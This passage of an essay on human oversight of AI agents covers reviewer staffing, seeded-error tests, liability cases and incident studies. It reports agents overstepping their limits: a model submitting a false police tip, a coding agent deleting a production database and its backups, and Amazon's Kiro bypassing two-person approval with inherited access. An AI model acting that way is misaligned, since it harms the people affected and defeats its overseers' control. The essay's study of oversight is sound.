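If each person reviews for at most five hours a day, four people can review every action briefly, or two can review only the riskiest ones. Reviewing all 2,000 actions for five minutes each would take 167 hours, or 34 people, and would stop 12 harmful actions at the same 60 per cent catch rate.

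The share of harmful actions that reviewers stop is the share that reaches them multiplied by their catch rate. This is 13.6 per cent when they review everything and 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 per cent when they review only the riskiest actions. The advantage assumes that the extra time improves the catch rate and that the sorting picks out harmful actions. If the catch rate stayed at 13.6 per cent, reviewers of the riskiest actions would stop only two harmful ones. If the sorting were no better than random, their 100 actions would include one harmful one, and they would stop about three a week.

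Sorting is still the better plan if the catch rate is above about 18 per cent. If the catch rate is 60 per cent, sorting is better as long as at least five of the 20 harmful actions reach a reviewer. Smaller errors in both assumptions could together make sorting worse. If eight harmful actions reached reviewers and they caught 30 per cent, they would stop 2.4 a day, slightly fewer than if they glanced at everything.

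The firm can test both assumptions by planting the errors before the sorting, so that it also sees how many never reach a person. Sampling the skipped actions would take much longer, because only five of the 1,900 are harmful and a random sample of 100 would miss all five about three times in four.

The hours can also differ between agents with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent.

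### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. Their measured catch rate is 70 per cent, but luck plays a large part in so small a test. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

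With a measured rate $\hat{p}$ of 0.70, $n$ = 20 errors and $z$ = 1.96 (the usual value for 95 per cent confidence), the range runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 errors, it narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent. The staffing plan assumed a catch rate of 60 per cent, which the larger test would support but the smaller one would leave in doubt. Even a perfect score on 20 errors is compatible with a true rate as low as 84 per cent.

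The test needs a similar number of correct cases. If a reviewer raises five false alarms in 100 correct cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. Gan and Gan calculate that, for a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.645, using 100 wrong and 100 correct cases gives an estimate of *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, and that using 400 correct cases reduces the error to 0.16.

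Detecting a decline is harder still. A firm would need about 350 seeded errors in each round to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the catch rate had dropped from 70 to 60 per cent. A small team will have to pool its results over several months, because one bad week is weak evidence of a decline.

### What a second reviewer adds

If each of two reviewers catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions independently, and either can stop an action, together they catch

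$$1 - (1 - 0.136)^2 \approx 25\%.$$

It would take seven such reviewers to exceed 60 per cent, and together they would spend 117 hours a day reviewing. False alarms also add up, so two reviewers who each wrongly reject 5 per cent of harmless actions will together reject nearly 10 per cent.

Even 25 per cent is optimistic because the formula assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. Two people who look at the same screen lack the same information and read the same persuasive explanation, so they tend to miss the same actions. Suppose the danger is visible on the screen for only a quarter of the harmful actions, and each reviewer independently catches 54.4 per cent of those and none of the rest. Each still catches 13.6 per cent of all harmful actions, but together they catch only about 20 per cent. If both always caught the same actions, the second reviewer would add nothing.

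A second reviewer is more useful if they see different evidence from the first. At the insurer, one adjuster might check the agent's proposal while another decides the claim from the customer's message and photographs without seeing the proposal. The same applies when the second reviewer is an AI, since Gan and Gan point out that a person and a model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

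### Why people miss rare errors

When only one action in a hundred is harmful, reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of the harmful ones than if harm were common. Wolfe and colleagues first examined this effect in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

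The cause seems to be a higher decision threshold more than any loss of ability. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. People also search less thoroughly, looking directly at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

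Airports continuously test whether baggage screeners notice threats. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard must attend remedial training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such tests also help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the extra displays raised the share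 of targets found from 68 to 76 per cent.

However, when students looked for both a T and an O, and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. An insurer that seeds only leak claims should therefore not expect adjusters to get better at noticing forged invoices. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

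The feedback reviewers receive may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people received feedback after every case, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. An insurer would do better to tell adjusters how they did on the seeded errors than to display "correct" after each routine approval.

Spotting a letter on a screen is very different from judging an insurance claim, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong when people review an agent's work. If the effect does occur there, sorting actions by risk has another advantage, because it raises the harmful share of what reviewers see from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. Adding five seeded errors a day to their 100 cases would take them 25 minutes and raise that share only to 19 per cent, so the test would not change the job much. The firm would have its 200 results after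 40 working days.

### Whether the law should require tests

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief for the economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed that the AI Act, then a draft, should make tests of human oversight mandatory for high-risk systems. The simplest test would compare outcomes under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter argued that if people failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law should limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials and argued that a system should not be used in its current form if people could not prevent its biases. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted, does not prescribe a test.

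Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of the reasoning and argue that requiring effective oversight is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work. But they expect that re-enacting an oversight process as an experiment after a dispute would be prohibitively expensive.

A routine test takes less work than a re-enactment because the cases go through the existing review queue. If an expert needs 20 minutes to build each of 200 cases with seeded errors, and a reviewer needs five minutes to judge it, those cases take 83 hours in total. Reviewing 100 actions a day at the same pace takes about 2,080 hours over a year of 250 working days. An annual test would therefore add 4 per cent, plus the time for the correct cases, which is a small addition for finding out whether the reviews do any good. The proportion would be much higher for a firm with one part-time reviewer.

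*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained, but could still pass an arrangement that doesn't work. Empirical tests provide real evidence, though they require expertise and the results may not transfer to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the stakes, because a checklist can give a clear result without showing whether the oversight works.

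Another objection is that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall, although rare targets remained harder to find. A firm can reduce the problem by telling staff that seeded errors exist without saying when they will appear, as airports do. If the tests keep reviewers alert, that is a benefit, but the score then measures how well reviewers perform when they expect tests, so the firm can't rely on it after the tests stop.

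The most serious weakness is that seeded errors may also be unlike real ones, and the same reviewers can catch most errors of one kind and miss most of another. The best defence is to copy errors the agent has made, using complaints, audits and near misses as sources, and to include omissions as well as wrong statements. Independent audits of approved cases provide a cross-check. If they keep finding a kind of error that was never in the test, the test needs new cases.

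Testers can't always plant an error, because some questions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, since its definitions conflict and no system can satisfy all of them. A firm can still test whether reviewers notice a pattern that breaks its own written policy, but reviewers could pass that test even if the policy were unfair. A legal duty to test therefore seems best justified for high-stakes decisions with a checkable answer, such as whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe.

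### Signs that oversight is failing

Between tests, a manager can watch the records for warning signs, though none proves that oversight is failing. The EDPS describes police in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend. It treats this as automation bias, but the police would also have agreed with the algorithm frequently if its assessments were usually right.

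| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | They have stopped reading | The agent is rarely wrong | Seed errors and see how many they approve |
| Reviews last a few seconds | They only glance at the case | The cases are simple | Compare times on easy and hard seeded cases, and check which files they opened |
| Approvals rise towards the end of a shift | Fatigue | Difficult cases arrive in the morning | Assign cases in random order |
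| Nobody ever stops the agent | They fear the consequences or don't know how | Nothing has gone badly wrong | Hold an unannounced drill on dummy cases |
| Reviewers feel very sure of their decisions | Complacency | They are good at the job | Compare confidence with results on seeded cases |
| One reviewer rejects far more than the others | There is no shared standard | That reviewer gets the doubtful cases | Give everyone the same seeded cases |

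Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends comparing confidence with accuracy and sharing the results of seeded tests anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity makes reviewers less likely to treat the tests as a trap.

### After a failed test

The firm should set the pass mark and the consequences before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. If reviewers fail, the first step is to rely on them less that same day. The insurer could lower the payment cap, hold rejection letters for longer, narrow the agent's permissions or suspend it. It could also ask adjusters to object whenever they have any doubt, and accept the extra false alarms for a while. Training alone is not enough because, as Gan and Gan point out, it can't protect decisions made before it takes effect.

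The next step is to review earlier decisions. Suppose reviewers have been stopping nine harmful actions a day, and the firm believed they caught 60 per cent. It would have concluded that 15 reached them each day and six got through. If the test puts the catch rate at 30 per cent, the estimate rises to 30 reaching them and 21 getting through each day, or 420 getting through over 20 working days. This estimate holds only if the real errors were about as hard to catch as the seeded ones, but it gives the firm an idea of how many old cases it may need to reopen.

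The firm then has to find the cause. Errors that everyone missed point to the screen, the written standard or the time allowed, whereas errors that only newer staff missed point to training. It would be unfair to discipline a reviewer for catching only three of five seeded errors, because their true catch rate could be anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent.

After the changes, the firm should retest reviewers on cases they have not seen. If they fail again, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. For the insurer, this would mean finding another protection against wrongful rejections or removing the agent's permission to propose rejections.

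## Deciding who answers when oversight fails

If the insurer's adjusters fail their retest and another wrongful rejection goes out, the customer will want somebody to explain it. Much of the explanation will lie in how the insurer set up the work. The screen it chose determined what an adjuster could have known, the hold it placed on outgoing letters determined whether anyone could have stopped the rejection, and its log determines whose name an investigator will find first.

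The person named in the log, the person who knew enough to prevent the harm and the person with the power to prevent it may be three different people. If the person named in the log had neither the knowledge nor the power, disciplining them leaves the cause in place, and the next person in the job will make the same mistake.

Assuming that a user should have noticed a failure is especially risky. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways that agents go wrong. The failures that users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than users who only found it plausible did. These opinions about scenarios don't measure what people would catch, but they suggest that a firm should find out what was on the user's screen before blaming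 the user for a serious failure.

### The person who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

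One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Many accounts of the accident focused on their error much more than on the people who had designed the panel.

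A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it, because people assume that whoever sits at the controls is in control, even after automation has taken over most of the decisions. A "liability sponge" is, more narrowly, a person who takes on legal liability that would otherwise fall on an employer or manufacturer, and a firm may create one deliberately. For example, a supplier's terms might make the user responsible for every action that follows a click on "approve". The supplier would then benefit from the approval prompt even if nobody read it. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, but many users would never go to court.

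However, not every operator who gets the blame is a moral crumple zone. A reviewer who had the information, time and authority to stop an error but didn't bother to look is at fault. An investigator therefore has to establish what the person could see and do before deciding whether they were at fault.

### Nine reasons to add a person

What the person was there to do also matters. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors, to take over when the system breaks down, to give reasons that justify a decision, to protect the dignity of the people it affects, or to bear liability. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job in human hands, or help users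 deal with the system.

These roles need different working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs expertise and evidence, but someone whose job is to slow down a series of account closures can do it just by waiting a day before each one. An employee who explains an agent's decisions to customers may have no power to change them. After an accident, people are likely to ask all three why they did not catch the error. An employer can prevent some of that unfairness by writing down each person's role.

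Crootof and colleagues also warn that adding a person creates a combined system with its own ways of failing, and they argue that the law should regulate that system as a whole. The experiments with physicians showed that a capable agent and a capable professional can still work badly together. When that happens, examining only the professional's conduct will miss part of the cause.

### Whether a named person helps

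Ben Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they expect oversight that, the evidence suggests, people can't reliably perform. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff and then, when someone criticises the algorithm, point to the staff who check it. This lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame to front-line workers.

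Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The agency would then have to explain why it expected the clerk to prevent bad decisions, instead of leaving the clerk to explain one after it happened.

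The main reply is that accountability also needs a particular person who had the power to act. A committee that approved an agent in March cannot stop it one night in June, and if it later has to explain a failure, it needs someone who can describe what happened. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight support this reply, because a person who met them could fairly be held responsible.

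A named reviewer can also warn managers about problems. Suppose an adjuster tells the head of claims in writing that 15 minutes is too short to review a leak claim. If the head of claims changes nothing and a wrongful rejection follows, they can't say they weren't warned. When approvals go through an anonymous queue, no one has a clear duty to send that warning.

The disagreement is about whether the person's power is real. Managers in the Polish employment offices could have pointed to their advisers' formal right to override the algorithm, even though some managers discouraged advisers from using it. This is why Green is right to demand evidence, and an employer can supply some of it by planting errors and holding unannounced stop drills. Managers who keep relying on reviewers after they fail those tests should answer for the result. It is reasonable to ask reviewers about the cases they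 let through if they have passed.

Green's proposal is harder to apply outside government. A private firm has no electorate, and an agent may change several times while the public debates one version. A firm's nearest equivalent to public approval is a risk committee that sees the test results, can refuse to deploy the agent, and has no members who will earn a bonus from the launch. This is weaker because the customers the agent may harm have no vote.

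### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The audible warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

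The warning was useless to Vasquez, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking towards her phone, and the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. So she had more control than Elish's term implies. But Uber had given her a monotonous monitoring job of the kind Bainbridge described, and had made it harder by removing the second operator from its test cars. The company could also check recordings of its operators, but rarely did.

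| | What the board found | What followed in law |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Probable cause: she failed to watch the road because of her phone | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber's test division | Contributing causes: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019; Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family |
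| Arizona's transport department | Contributing cause: insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing | No criminal charge |

The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired, as a contributing factor.

The board investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not decide guilt, whereas a prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant committed a crime. That is easier to do against a driver who looked at her phone than against a company whose failures consisted of many decisions by many people. As a result, only the driver was prosecuted, and the people who designed her job did not have to defend it in criminal court.

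A firm can't change the criminal law, but it can record who made the decisions that shape an overseer's job. If a manager had to sign the decision to remove the second operator, and state the reasons and the expected effect on attention, an investigator could question the manager as well as the overseer, and the manager might consider the decision more carefully.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), there was no operator to blame. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

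Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

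The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's misleading information and lost money as a result. Air Canada said he could have found the correct rule by following the link, but it did not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

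The deployer was held responsible because it had chosen to speak to customers through the chatbot and could compare the chatbot's replies with its own policy. Moffatt didn't have to find the programmer, prove how the software worked or identify an employee who should have checked it. Holding the deployer responsible protects customers better than searching for the individual at fault, and it gives the deployer a reason to do that search itself.

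The case is a limited guide to agents. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, the sum was small, and the chatbot gave information rather than taking an action. The dispute did not involve the chatbot's builder, so the decision doesn't settle how the airline and a supplier should share the loss.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

When an AI company runs its own agent, it is both builder and deployer, and the people the agent affects may not know they were part of a test. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders on 18 July 2026, leaving the name and contact fields blank. It falsely claimed that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

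Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News report, quotes the company's explanation. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had considered the risk of acting on real websites but left this gap.

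Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. Until then the police had not known about the tip, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the homicide investigators. Although the police had the tip throughout, only Anthropic had reason to look for it.

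Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. Anthropic judged that the incidents of this kind it had identified so far had had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both judgments can be correct, since the tip did little damage because it ended up in the spam folder, not because of Anthropic's supervision.

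In Bovens's terms, Anthropic explained its conduct and the police passed judgment on it. The police could impose few consequences beyond public criticism. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The company accounted for the failure as an organisation, which avoided turning a junior employee into a moral crumple zone. To judge the supervision, an outsider would also need to know who was assigned to review those runs, how often they did so and what they looked for.

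### Incidents in which nobody could step in

Most failures do not get this much public explanation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections of reported harms and controversies. The researchers searched the 3,754 records held in June 2026 for 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title, and found 979. They removed 29 duplicates, checked the rest against the linked news reports, and excluded another 255 for reasons such as the system not being an agent or having caused no harm.

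They then recorded what had broken down between the agent and the people around it. An incident could involve several kinds of breakdown. They also separated incidents in which a person took part in each step from those in which the agent took the lead, which they call low and high autonomy. The percentages here follow from their counts:

| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | 242 with high autonomy | 453 with low autonomy |
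|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 38 (16%) | 114 (25%) |
| People could see the failure but had no timely chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 54 (22%) | 6 (1%) |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 42 (6%) | 17 (7%) | 25 (6%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 42 (6%) | 20 (8%) | 22 (5%) |

Because the categories overlap, between 60 and 102 incidents involved either no timely chance to intervene or an attempt that failed. In those cases, a more attentive overseer would have helped little at that point.

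In one of the 60, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete a production database and all its backups at a company called PocketOS. The 42 included the deletion of the safety researcher's emails described earlier. She could not stop it from her phone, and by the time she reached her computer to end the program, she had lost more than 200 messages.

The percentages do not measure how often agents fail in these ways. The collections depend on what journalists and others report, so they probably contain too many severe cases and too few that a company caught and kept quiet. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between the counts. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots, which make up much of the low-autonomy group. Their search also missed some incidents. They checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found 23 that should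 have been in the study, which suggests that about 230 were missing overall.

The cases still show how design can remove the overseer's chance to act. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible for failures like these.

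### One deletion, four designs

Suppose a firm that lets holiday cottages has 60,000 customer records. On Monday a marketing assistant asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent treats any two records with the same surname and address as belonging to one person, and picks out 4,000 for deletion. But 900 of those are for a different person in the same household, and their bookings disappear with the records. An IT administrator had given the agent permission to delete records, and the firm keeps its backups for only three days.

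The firm might have supervised the agent in four ways.

When the agent needs user approval, the assistant sees a prompt to approve deleting 4,000 duplicate records. She expected duplicates, so the number looks plausible. She could refuse, but the prompt does not show the agent's matching rule or any of the records.

With expert review, the manager of the customer database gets the matching rule, half an hour, and 50 randomly chosen pairs of records with full names and dates of birth. Since 22.5 per cent of the deletions are wrong, the sample should contain about

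$$50 \times \frac{900}{4000} \approx 11$$

wrong pairs, and the chance that it contains none is about three in a million. An expert who approves the deletion after that has a lot to explain.

An automated check blocks any deletion of more than 5,000 records. This deletion is within the limit, so it goes through without anyone seeing it. The outcome depends on that number, which somebody set months ago.

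If the work is audited afterwards, the agent deletes the records immediately and an auditor reviews the week's work on Friday. The auditor finds the mistake within an hour, but the last backup from before the deletion expired on Thursday.

| Design | Who knew | Who could act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Nobody; the assistant knew only the number of records | The assistant, with no sign that she should | The log names the assistant, but the manager who chose this prompt as the safeguard should answer |
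| Expert review | The database manager, if she read the sample | The database manager, before the deletion | The database manager for her decision; her employer if it cut her time or hid the evidence |
| Automated check | Nobody | The software at the time; the owner of the limit beforehand | The owner of the limit, or the supplier if the check did not work as described |
| Audit afterwards | The auditor, four days later | Nobody before the deletion; IT staff until Thursday, if somebody had told them | Whoever let the agent delete without prior review and kept backups for less time than the audit took |

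The table concerns responsibility within the firm. The customers who lost their bookings have a claim against the firm itself under any of the designs, much as Moffatt did against Air Canada, and they shouldn't have to find out which employee did what.

The assistant still has some responsibility under user approval. If the firm had trained her to ask for a sample before any large deletion, and the agent could have supplied one, her failure to ask would count against her. Without that training, blaming her on the basis of the log would make her a moral crumple zone.

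Expert review gives the fairest answer because the person who takes the blame also has the knowledge and power to prevent the mistake. It takes half an hour of that person's time for each large deletion, so the firm couldn't use it for every small change. The administrator's choice of which permission to grant matters in all four designs. If the agent had only been able to hide records for 30 days before they disappeared, the firm could have restored the bookings under any of the designs. As Wang and colleagues point out, people can undo an action only if it leaves intact whatever they need to reverse it, so somebody has to decide before the agent runs what it must preserve.

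Combining the designs would catch more errors, but the firm should still name one person for each decision.

### What to write down before the agent starts

A firm can settle most of this in a document of a couple of pages, which it should write before it knows who will need to defend themselves. For each role, the document should name a person and a deputy, and state the role's purpose and the information and time that come with it. The person should confirm in writing that they have this information and time, and should be able to decline the role if they don't. Otherwise the document may only create a liability sponge, someone who takes the blame for failures they had no means to prevent. It should also name the people who chose the permissions, the workload and the limits, because a log of approvals will not include them.

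The document should also state who may stop the agent without asking anyone, how they do it, and who may restart it. Typing "stop" into the conversation is unreliable, as the researcher whose emails disappeared found. The method should work outside the agent's interface, for instance by cutting off its access to the database, and night-shift staff must be able to use it. The firm should promise in writing not to punish anyone who stops the agent in good faith, even if nothing was wrong.

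The logs should let an investigator reconstruct the decision, so they should include a copy of what the prompt showed the assistant as well as her approval. The firm should also record the agent's instructions and version, the permissions in force and who granted them, and how many other requests the reviewer had handled that day. Someone other than the reviewer and the agent's owner should control these records. They are partly there to protect the reviewer, who may need to show that the crucial fact was not on the screen.

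For incidents, the document should set separate time limits for finding a problem and for reporting it. In the Philadelphia case, finding the tip took eight times as long as reporting it. A firm that promised to notify everyone within a day of discovery would still have taken 73 days if it had found the tip just as late. Firms therefore need a schedule for checking, such as a review each morning of whatever the agent sent outside the company the day before. They also need a way for outsiders to report problems, since outsiders may notice them first.

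Wang and colleagues found that neither incident collection records several facts that would help in assigning responsibility. An internal incident form could ask for them:

- how much freedom the agent had;
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm;
- whether there was a point at which a person had to approve;
- whether anyone could undo the result;
- who suffered the harm.

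The form should also be available for near misses. If the database manager catches the 900 wrong deletions in time, the firm learns that the agent's matching rule is bad and that the administrator granted too much access, without suffering the harm.

### Dividing the answers between builder and deployer

The document must also cover the firm's suppliers, because a single agent may involve several. In the PocketOS case, Cursor made the coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent used an access token from the hosting company Railway. PocketOS had the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. After the deletion, one could reasonably ask PocketOS why the agent could reach the token, Railway why the token allowed so much, and Cursor why its agent did not stop to ask, and no single reviewer could have answered all three questions.

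For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes some of this division between provider and deployer, but other agents depend mainly on the contract. A reasonable division follows what each company controls:

| Question after a failure | The builder should explain | The deployer should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this? | The model version, the built-in instructions and any known faults | The task, its own instructions and the data it supplied |
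| Why was the agent able to? | The default permissions, and whether narrower ones were available | The permissions it granted and did not withdraw |
| Why did nobody stop it? | Whether the stop control worked and the screen showed the action | Whether a competent person was on duty with the time and authority to act |
| Why could nobody undo it? | Whether the product could delay or reverse the action | Whether it kept backups and had tried to restore them |
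| Who else is at risk? | It warns other customers and corrects the fault | It finds and informs the people affected |

The deployer can't investigate a failure without the builder's help, so before it signs the contract, it should get the builder to promise access to the logs the builder holds, notice before the model or the automatic checks change, and a named contact who must respond within a fixed time. If the builder changes the agent, the deployer should answer for the new behaviour if it was given notice and skipped the retest, but not if it was given no notice and so had no chance to test the agent.

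The contract decides only how the companies share the cost. It should not require a customer to pursue each of them in turn, and it can't excuse either company from dealing with the people harmed. Where one company both builds and runs the agent, as Uber and Anthropic each did, there is no second company to ask these questions. That company should have someone outside the team that ran the agent investigate, with access to both columns of answers and permission to report the findings to the people affected.
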